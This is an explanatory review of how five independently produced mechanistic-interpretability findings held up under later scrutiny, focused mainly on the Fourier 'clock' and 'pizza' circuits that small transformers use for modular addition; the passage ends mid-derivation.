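# Which Independently Produced Interpretability Findings Survived Later Scrutiny

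## Background: the five findings, who made them, and how a finding is re-examined

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal quantities a neural network computes from its input and how it combines them to produce an output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared it to a programmer trying to turn a complicated compiled program back into readable source code. The field grew fast between 2021 and 2024, and much of that growth happened outside the large AI companies, in university groups, in mentoring programmes, and on web forums where unaffiliated researchers posted results. Five findings from those years have since been tested enough to judge which parts of them were right.

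### The five findings and their authors

The earliest of the five findings concerns induction heads, components of a language model that continue repeated patterns. When a phrase has occurred before, they make the model more likely to continue it the same way. Elhage and colleagues named them in December 2021, and in March 2022 *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they account for much of what a model picks up from its prompt. Both papers came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and first appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability work. The finding is therefore not independent, but it is included because researchers outside Anthropic did much of the later testing.

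*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), posted on the Alignment Forum in August 2022, explained how a small network adds numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network turns the numbers into angles and uses trigonometry to add them. In *Interlude*, a blog post about the result, Nanda wrote that he had left Anthropic a few months before to try independent research. The full paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), was presented as a talk at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It lists Neel Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt as members of the University of California, Berkeley.

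Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), a team from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University, found that the model encodes the state of the board in a form that simple linear readouts could not recover. In March 2023 Nanda posted a simpler account on the Alignment Forum, that the encoding is linear if each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) published that account as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* at the BlackboxNLP workshop in December 2023. The paper lists Nanda as "Independent"; he had an employer by then but did the work as a personal project. Andrew Lee was at the University of Michigan, and Martin Wattenberg, who also co-wrote the original Othello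 paper, was at Harvard.

In February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins published a forum post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, about glitch tokens, a set of odd vocabulary entries that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 misbehave and sometimes insult the user. Later work took up the explanation that these entries had rarely appeared in the models' training data. The post came out of two months at SERI-MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors.

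The fifth finding concerns sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild another network's activations using only a few of their many units at a time. The hope is that each unit stands for one recognisable property. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey released their paper as a preprint in September 2023 and published it at ICLR in 2024. Their affiliations included EleutherAI (an open research collective), Apollo Research (a small safety organisation) and the same mentoring programme as the glitch-token authors. Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder study about three weeks after the preprint, too soon to be a reply.

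The findings are therefore independent only in a limited sense. Nanda worked on three of the five, as an author of both Anthropic papers on induction heads, the modular addition work and the linear account of Othello-GPT. Four of the findings came from outside the big laboratories' research staff, but the people involved knew the laboratories' methods well, and Nanda had helped to develop them.

### What a transformer does with a sequence

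All five findings concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Such a transformer takes a sequence and predicts the next item. For example, after the text "The grey cat slept. The grey", a sensible guess for the next word is "cat".

The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This text has seven: "The", "grey", "cat", "slept", the full stop, "The" and "grey". Tokens can also represent things other than language. Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the modular addition network receives two numbers and an equals sign.

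An embedding table then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 128 numbers in the modular addition network, 512 in Othello-GPT, and up to tens of thousands in large models. Both copies of "grey" get the same token vector, so the second one's vector does not yet contain any information about the cat mentioned earlier.

From here on, each position carries a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues built much of their method on this fact, because a researcher can split a sum into its parts and ask how much each component contributed.

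A layer has two parts, the attention heads and the MLP layer. The attention heads move information between positions, and in a model of this kind a head can copy only from its own position or earlier ones. In the example, a head working at the second "grey" might put most of its weight on the position of "cat" and copy information about that token to its own position. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study which positions a head copies from separately from what it copies. The MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It passes the vector at each position through simple units called neurons and adds the output to that vector. MLP layers were harder to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, which they called a major weakness.

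After the last layer, a final table turns the vector at the second "grey" into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. If the network has handled the repetition well, "cat" has the highest probability.

None of this shows what the numbers mean. Researchers have no reason to expect even the 40th number in the residual stream to mean something by itself, because they could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get exactly the same outputs. They need further tools to find the meaningful directions.

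### Probes, ablations and other interventions

To test whether the vector at the second "grey" already contains the information that an animal followed the first one, a researcher could collect thousands of similar texts, record the corresponding vector in each, and train a small classifier to predict "animal" or "not animal" from that vector alone. This classifier is called a probe, and a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. If the probe does well on texts it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the vector.

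A powerful probe can compute the property from simpler information in the network, so its success doesn't show that the network computed the property itself. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. A probe's score also means little without a baseline, the score one would get without the claimed mechanism. Li and colleagues found that probes on an Othello network with random, untrained weights still beat a constant guess, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

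More important, a network can contain information that it never uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain this in terms of causal inference, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. Predicting refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode some other property that drives both the activations and the refusal.

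To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing it and observing the effect. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component or replaces its output with an average. If ablating one attention head makes the logit for "cat" collapse, the prediction depended on that head. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more delicate intervention, activation patching, as three runs of the network. In the running example, the first run uses the original text and stores every internal value. The second uses an altered text, "The grey dog slept. The grey", for which the right answer is "dog". The third repeats one of these runs with a single component's value swapped in from the other. Putting the "dog" value into the "cat" run tests whether the original value was necessary, and putting the "cat" value into the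 "dog" run tests whether it is sufficient to bring "cat" back. Researchers can also edit activations directly, as Li and colleagues did when they changed the encoded board and checked whether the predicted moves became legal on the new one.

Interventions are better evidence than probes, but they can mislead too. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that a badly chosen alteration can push the network into states it never enters in normal use, where the measured effects may be spurious. They add that measuring the outcome in probabilities instead of logits can change how components appear to rank in importance. Ablating an important component can also show almost no effect, because some networks have backup components that take over when the main one is gone. A successful intervention supports a causal claim for the inputs the researchers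 tried, but Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not show they have found *the* mechanism.

### Four claims inside one finding

A typical finding in this field is that a certain network does a certain thing in a certain way. Such a finding contains at least four claims, and later work can refute one of them without refuting the rest.

An interpretability finding can involve four claims. The first is that the structure exists, meaning that the vectors or components have the pattern the researchers describe. The second is that the structure causes the behaviour. Probes roughly test the first claim, and interventions the second. The third, often implied only by the word "the" in a phrase like "the circuit", is that the structure is the whole mechanism or the only one. The fourth is that the same thing occurs in other models.

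The claim that authors most easily make without evidence is that their mechanism is the only one. Makou and colleagues tested this claim on a task much like the "grey cat" example, in which a model has to copy a token from an earlier occurrence. They ran an automated search for the responsible circuit (a subset of a network's components and connections) 75 times across five models of the Pythia family, varying only how common the tokens were. The searches returned visibly different circuits that performed the same function. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Two different circuit diagrams for the same task therefore do not necessarily conflict.

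Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less comforting result on a different task, identifying which of two named people receives something in a sentence. Mahale ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and reduced each result to a short statement of where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. The circuits were also not interchangeable in function. This is hard to reconcile with Makou and colleagues' result, though the two studies differ in task and method, and Mahale tested only one model. Neither study retests any of the five findings as originally made, but both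 give good reason to treat "this is the mechanism" as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Anyone claiming that a mechanism recurs in other models has to specify which of its properties recur. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention heads that focus on the previous token through the training of four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds (different random starting weights) for each. The heads emerged at about the same point in training, around a thousand steps in, but their position in the network varied considerably more. The claim that other models have this head would therefore hold up here, though a claim about its layer might not.

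Since the parts of a finding can fare so differently, verdicts belong to claims and not to papers. There are four:

- A claim *held* if later tests that could have refuted it confirmed it substantially as first stated.
- It was *refined* if later work kept part of it but narrowed, corrected or restated it.
- It was *overturned* if later evidence contradicts it as first stated.
- It is *disputed* if the published evidence still conflicts.

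A claim that nobody has tested again gets none of these, however often other papers cite it. The Othello work shows why each claim should be assessed separately. Li and colleagues claimed that the network's encoding of the board affects its moves and that the encoding has no simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg supported the first claim with their own interventions but, contrary to the second, found a linear form.

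### How later work re-examines a finding

The mildest way to re-examine a finding is to retrain the same network from different random seeds and check whether the mechanism appears again. Adding a missing baseline takes little more work and can cast more doubt on the finding. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which features got high automated interpretability scores even on random structure, so a high score alone no longer proves much. Researchers can also run stronger causal tests, either by intervening where the original work reported only a correlation, or by replacing a crude ablation with one that removes everything except the proposed mechanism. Others test whether the finding holds in a different architecture, or in a working language model instead of a toy network.

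A new task can test the method of analysis as well as the mechanism. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found a dense mix of frequencies, unlike the sparse solution for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributed the difference to those studies' use of a transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, the network's solution looked sparse too.

Another way to re-examine a finding is to check whether the original code still runs. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had AI agents re-execute 30 pieces of interpretability research and found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90 percent. That figure is weaker evidence about published work than it seems, because only ten of the 30 were human-written and many of the failures were as minor as a missing software package.

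People understandably doubted early on whether findings like these would last. Nanda got the core Othello result in about 20 hours, and the modular addition network has a single layer. Three of the five findings began as forum posts or on a company's own site. ICLR later accepted the modular addition paper, but readers had already been building on the post for months. In a series of forum posts in 2023, Stephen Casper, one of the field's best-known critics, argued that interpretability needed the rigour of engineering. Lan and colleagues cite those posts when discussing the habit of showing results only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples. Nanda defended the modular addition work in a later comment under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, calling it "genuinely detailed, rigorous and successfully reverse-engineered", while granting that some details of even this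 tiny model remained unclear. His defence of his own paper is weak evidence, but other researchers can at least check a claim about the whole mechanism of such a small network. More peer review would not necessarily have solved the problem. Lan and colleagues, who think a free-form start was healthy for a young field, open with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, which a third paper later found to be partly right.

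## The Fourier algorithm for modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. There are only p² input pairs, so a large enough network could store all the answers. Each number is given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn from examples alone that 4 comes after 3.

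### Grokking

Interpretability researchers took up this task because of an odd training pattern known as grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. Their most dramatic run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Accuracy on the training half was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

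Memorising explains the network's early success on the training half, but to succeed later on questions it never saw, the network must have found some rule. Power and colleagues did not work out the rule, but they found a clue when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and saw that the numbers lay along a loop. They also found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, greatly reduced the amount of data a network needed.

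### The algorithm step by step

Nanda and colleagues claimed that the rule is trigonometry, in four steps.

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** The network settles on a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. For each one, let w = 2πk/p. The embedding table replaces a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Raising a by one moves its point k/p of the way round.

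2. **Add the angles.** The network computes the coordinates of the combined angle using two school identities:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. **Compare the result with every possible answer.** For each candidate c, the network computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower if it isn't.

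4. **Add up the scores.** The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies.

Taking the remainder requires no separate step, because angles wrap around after a full turn. Step 2 is hard because each identity multiplies a term that depends on a by a term that depends on b, and a weighted sum cannot produce such a product. Step 3 also involves products, but it is easy because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store.

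On a 12-hour clock, suppose a = 9, b = 5 and the frequency is 1, so that each hour is 30 degrees. Then 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give a combined cosine of 0.5 and a combined sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The right answer therefore scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Frequency 5 moves each number by 150 degrees per hour instead of 30, so it places those neighbours almost opposite the right answer:

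| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 2 and its best rivals, 0 and 4, score 1. The lead has grown from 0.13 to 1.

A larger modulus makes the problem worse. With p = 113, each frequency on its own gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. At frequency 14, for example, that answer is eight places off. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules that answer out. A network could also widen a narrow lead by scaling up its weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights.

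### Evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, and reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on the rest after around 10,000 epochs.

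To look for waves in the weights, they used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. This modulus has 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding table had appreciable strength at only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits had the same structure. It consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and the remainder was less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's size. Along each direction, a single wave in a + b explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance in the neuron activations. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits.

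The researchers tested whether the network depends on these waves by altering the network and measuring its loss, which is the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that guesses evenly among 113 answers has a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
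| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neuron activations | 0.00000006 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

The last row is the most persuasive. Removing ten directions out of a possible 512 makes the network do worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the middle rows are tiny in absolute terms, since the network already answered every pair correctly, but they show that nothing outside the key frequencies was helping. The test that replaced neurons with formulas is less complete than the others, because it covered only the 433 neurons that a single frequency described well and left the other 79 unchanged.

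Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, showed the same pattern, with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies themselves differed. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of data, and concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some variation of the algorithm. But in a network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, the sum of cosines explained only 64 percent of the variance in the logits. Networks trained with dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training) instead of weight decay had embeddings that were not sparse in frequency.

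Outside researchers have also reproduced the original measurements. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) downloaded the published network, ran it on all 12,769 pairs, and got 100 percent accuracy and the same loss.

### Following the circuit before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could check saved copies of the network to see when the algorithm had appeared. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while accuracy on new questions still looks flat.

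The first, restricted loss, is measured with only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies left in the logits. If it falls, the algorithm is getting better at the task. The second, excluded loss, is measured on the training pairs with only the key frequencies removed. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should raise the loss only slightly. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to rely on the algorithm even for pairs it had memorised.

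The two measures divided training into three phases. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised, and the key frequencies played no part. From then until epoch 9,400, the algorithm was forming. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the total size of the weights dropped sharply and the test loss suddenly fell. The researchers argue that the network now had two ways to answer the training pairs, and that weight decay removed memorisation because it needed larger weights. On this account, the test loss fell when the memorised answers were removed, well after the general method was in place.

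The amount of data matters for the same reason. A network trained on at least 60 percent of the pairs generalised immediately, but one trained on 10 or 20 percent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. When there are few pairs, the network can easily store the answers, so there is little pressure to replace them with a general method.

A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. It also notes that the main limitation of these measures is that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and apply them backwards. For modular addition, this requires knowing which frequencies the network ended up with. Nanda and colleagues partly avoided this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, which gave broadly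 similar curves. This approach still requires knowing to look at frequencies, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

### Two other routes to the same features

Two pieces of theoretical work arrive at the same waves by a different method, which suggests that the Fourier algorithm is not just a quirk of one network and its close relatives.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the problem without any training. Gromov, a physicist at Meta and the University of Maryland, knew of the 2022 forum post but used a much simpler network, with one hidden layer, no attention, and neurons that square their input. Each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, both at the same frequency. Squaring a sum produces a cross term, and the cross term is the product that step 2 requires:

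(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + 2 cos x cos y

The last term equals cos(x+y) + cos(x−y), so the neuron's output contains the wanted wave in a + b and several unwanted ones. To suppress the unwanted waves, Gromov gave each neuron's two input waves random phases, or starting points, and set the phase of its output wave to the sum of those phases. The wanted waves from all the neurons then line up and reinforce one another. The unwanted ones keep their random phases and largely cancel out if there are enough neurons.

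Gromov then trained networks of this design with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, the optimiser that Nanda and colleagues had used. In both cases, the phases approximately obeyed the same rule. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the hand-built one to reach perfect accuracy, because training can find better phases than random choice does. Gromov had only experimental evidence that his weights also work with the transformer's ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proved that weights of this form give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of ReLU neurons grows.

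These experiments also overturn, as a general rule, Nanda and colleagues' conclusion that grokking needs weight decay or some other regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). They based that conclusion on their own networks, which did not grok without it. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularisation, though adding it made grokking faster.

A hand-built solution shows that a network can do modular addition with waves, but not why training produces that solution rather than one of the many others. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) offered a reason. A network's margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer, measured on the question where the gap is smallest, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Earlier theory had shown that when regularisation is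 very weak, the weights that minimise the training objective nearly maximise the margin. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a maximum-margin network of Gromov's design, each neuron uses exactly one frequency and has phases that obey Gromov's rule, and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

The proof considers a neuron with three sets of weights, one for a, one for b and one for the output. The neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of the three sets at that frequency. If the neuron splits its weight budget evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to about 0.71 of its single-frequency value, because the budget limits the squares of the strengths. The product of the three strengths then falls to about 0.35, so the two frequencies together contribute about 0.71 of what one would have. The best neurons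 therefore use a single frequency. Other solutions answer every question correctly without this concentration, but they have smaller margins.

The theorem is narrower than its agreement with the transformer might suggest. It assumes squaring neurons, a hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons, an unusual way of measuring weight size, and training on all the pairs, where grokking does not arise. It describes the best solution but does not guarantee that training finds it. In the researchers' experiments, networks that met the assumptions came close to the predicted margin, and their neurons were almost perfectly single-frequency. In networks with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, a neuron's main frequency typically carried about 90 percent of its strength. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows the weights through training to explain how the waves emerge,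 which the theorem does not address.

The theorem requires all the frequencies, 56 for p = 113, yet the transformer used five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) largely resolved this apparent contradiction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They proved that a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a reasonable margin. They also found that simple networks stop using every frequency when given either more layers or a trainable embedding table, which the transformer has.

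The waves also appear beyond transformers and one-layer networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a sparse set of frequencies in a network that reads its inputs one after another. Waves in a + b fitted the quantities in the network's last layer with errors below 1 percent. On this evidence, the claim that networks solve modular addition with sines and cosines has held.

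### How the network forms the products

The evidence for step 2 is weaker than for the other steps. Nanda and colleagues read the input waves directly from the embedding table and the output waves directly from the output weights. They showed by intervention that the network needs the waves in a + b that the neurons carry, but they mostly inferred how those waves arise.

Attention is one way to multiply, because a head's output is an attention weight times the vector it copies, and both can vary with the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's attention weight followed a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*, with 98 to 99 percent of the variance explained. In two of the four heads, the copied vector was concentrated on the same frequency as the attention weight, as step 2 requires.

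Those two heads work at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have attention weights that add up to almost exactly 1 and copy nearly identical vectors, so together they pass on a plain sum of a's waves and b's waves. No head multiplies the waves at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so their products must arise in the MLP layer. The fitted formulas confirm that the neurons there output products, but don't explain how a ReLU neuron turns a sum into a product. Removing all the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, but this doesn't show whether the heads multiply or only add. The loss would be very high in either case, because the heads are the only route by which information about a and b reaches the position where the network answers.

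*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how ReLU neurons can produce the angle w(a+b) in networks where attention only averages its inputs. The average of two points on a circle, at angles wa and wb, lies at an angle of w(a+b)/2 or directly opposite. The MLP layer then doubles that angle, which gives w(a+b) in either case. A single ReLU neuron does this crudely, but the sum over many neurons with different phases approximates an integral that does it well.

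Fuentes and colleagues also tested this step. They fed the published network inputs that vary continuously, including values that correspond to no actual number, and followed each key frequency from the embedding to the MLP layer's contribution to the logits. True multiplication of points on a circle would turn a very small circle of inputs into another circle. The trained network typically produced ellipses about twice as long as they were wide, and at frequency 42 it flipped the circle over, as a mirror would, at about a fifth of the points tested. Training brought the network closer to multiplication but did not make it exact. The distortion does not make the network's answers wrong, and its size had almost no relation to how clearly the right answer won. But the product formulas describe the network's results on real inputs better than they describe its inner workings.

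*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) strengthened this doubt. It found that the input to the first layer of neurons is close to a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, even in networks with trainable attention. This is what we would expect from the pizza circuit, a rival proposal in which the network adds the two points as vectors without adding their angles before the MLP layer.

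## Clock and pizza circuits: two algorithms or one

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named Nanda and colleagues' method the clock circuit. This method has to multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*. The paper also reported that very similar networks use another method, the pizza circuit, which does not need this multiplication.

Their result counted against universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If a small change in design produces a different algorithm even for modular addition, an explanation of one network may not apply to another. In 2025 a group centred on McGill University challenged the result in two papers, and argued in the second that clock circuits do not arise in ordinary training.

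### How the pizza circuit works

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. They compared the standard design, whose attention weights depend on the inputs, with a uniform-attention design, in which each head gives both numbers the same fixed weight. Uniform attention can only add vectors, so the ReLU neurons in the MLP layer have to do the rest of the computation.

Both circuits start by placing the numbers on a circle, with w = 2πk/59 for frequency k. The clock circuit then adds the angles. The pizza circuit takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

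cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in brackets is a point on the circle at half the combined angle. The factor in front pulls the midpoint towards the centre, and for some pairs it is negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same total therefore lie on one straight line through the centre. The areas closest to each line look like two opposite pizza slices, hence the name.

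The network finds the total by doubling the midpoint's angle, which gives the same result whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees, so their midpoint is at 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the edge. Doubling 210 gives 420, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Neurons can do this with absolute values alone, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

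The two circuits give these logits for a candidate answer c at one frequency:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

As before, the network adds up the scores over its frequencies. Both formulas give the right answer the highest score, but in the pizza circuit its margin over the other answers shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 0 and 6 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 1 and 7, so a pizza circuit with only this frequency cannot distinguish a total of 6 from a total of 8.

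No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but 0 and 29 come close when it is 59. At frequency 1, the factor for this pair is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.03, so all 59 candidates score between −0.03 and 0.03. At frequency 2, 29 is almost a full turn away from 0, and the factor is nearly 1. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs with a small factor at one frequency have a larger factor at another. The main uniform-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied relied mostly on frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which give this pair factors of about 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39.

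The researchers tested for this weakness by deleting everything from the embedding table except chosen circles. With one circle left, the uniform-attention network got 32.8 percent of the answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent. The standard network reached 100 percent with three circles, and its accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b. With one circle left in the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 percent.

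### The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues also defined two measures for sorting networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. In the pizza circuit, the logit depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so both responses point in the same direction and the measure is 100 percent. In the clock circuit, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the responses generally differ. The uniform-attention network scored 99.37 percent and the standard one 33.36 percent.

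Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the spread among all pairs. It is close to 0 if the logit depends mainly on a − b, as in the pizza circuit, and close to 1 if the logit doesn't depend on a − b. The uniform-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

To find where networks switch from one circuit to the other, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, which sets the mix of attention weights from entirely uniform (0) to entirely learned (1). Networks with low rates scored as pizza circuits and those with high rates as clock circuits, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to switch to the clock circuit. Their explanation was that a wider MLP layer can do more of the computation, while an attention weight remains a single number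 however wide the network is.

The same paper gives evidence that learned attention does not guarantee a clock. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, the researchers found a network with fully learned attention that scored 0.995 on gradient symmetricity and 0.156 on distance irrelevance, which makes it a pizza by both measures. In another network with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. The researchers also suggested that some networks might run the clock circuit at some frequencies and the pizza circuit at others. Nanda and colleagues' original network seems to be such a mixture, since its attention heads multiplied waves at only two of the five key frequencies.

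Zhong and colleagues plotted the sharp transition only for networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which were 34 percent of their one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for later study.

### How the neurons double an angle

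Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the MLP layer and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this did not show how the layer does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explained the doubling as an approximate integral and worked out each neuron's role in networks with uniform attention.

Each neuron in these networks responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, which its input phase φ determines. Its output weights form a wave over the candidate answers, with a phase of their own. The output phase turned out to be almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle. The integral that these neurons approximate together runs over all phases from −π to π:

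∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the kind of numerical integration that estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. In the main network, which had 512 neurons for four key frequencies, the sum differed from the exact integral by only 3 to 5 percent.

This explanation also made it possible to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights, without running the MLP layer on every input. The limit was 48 to 70 percent, which is far looser than the true error but still useful, since only a limit of 100 percent or more would have been worthless. Among 151 networks with different random seeds, 100 had neurons whose main input and output frequencies always matched, and 78 of those clearly showed the doubled phases at every key frequency, so the mechanism is common in this design but not inevitable.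 *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* found the same doubled and evenly spread phases in networks that have no attention and simply add the two inputs.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* also turned up a puzzle. The clock formula fitted the main network's logits better than the pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, even though uniform attention cannot multiply. The cause was a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

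−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

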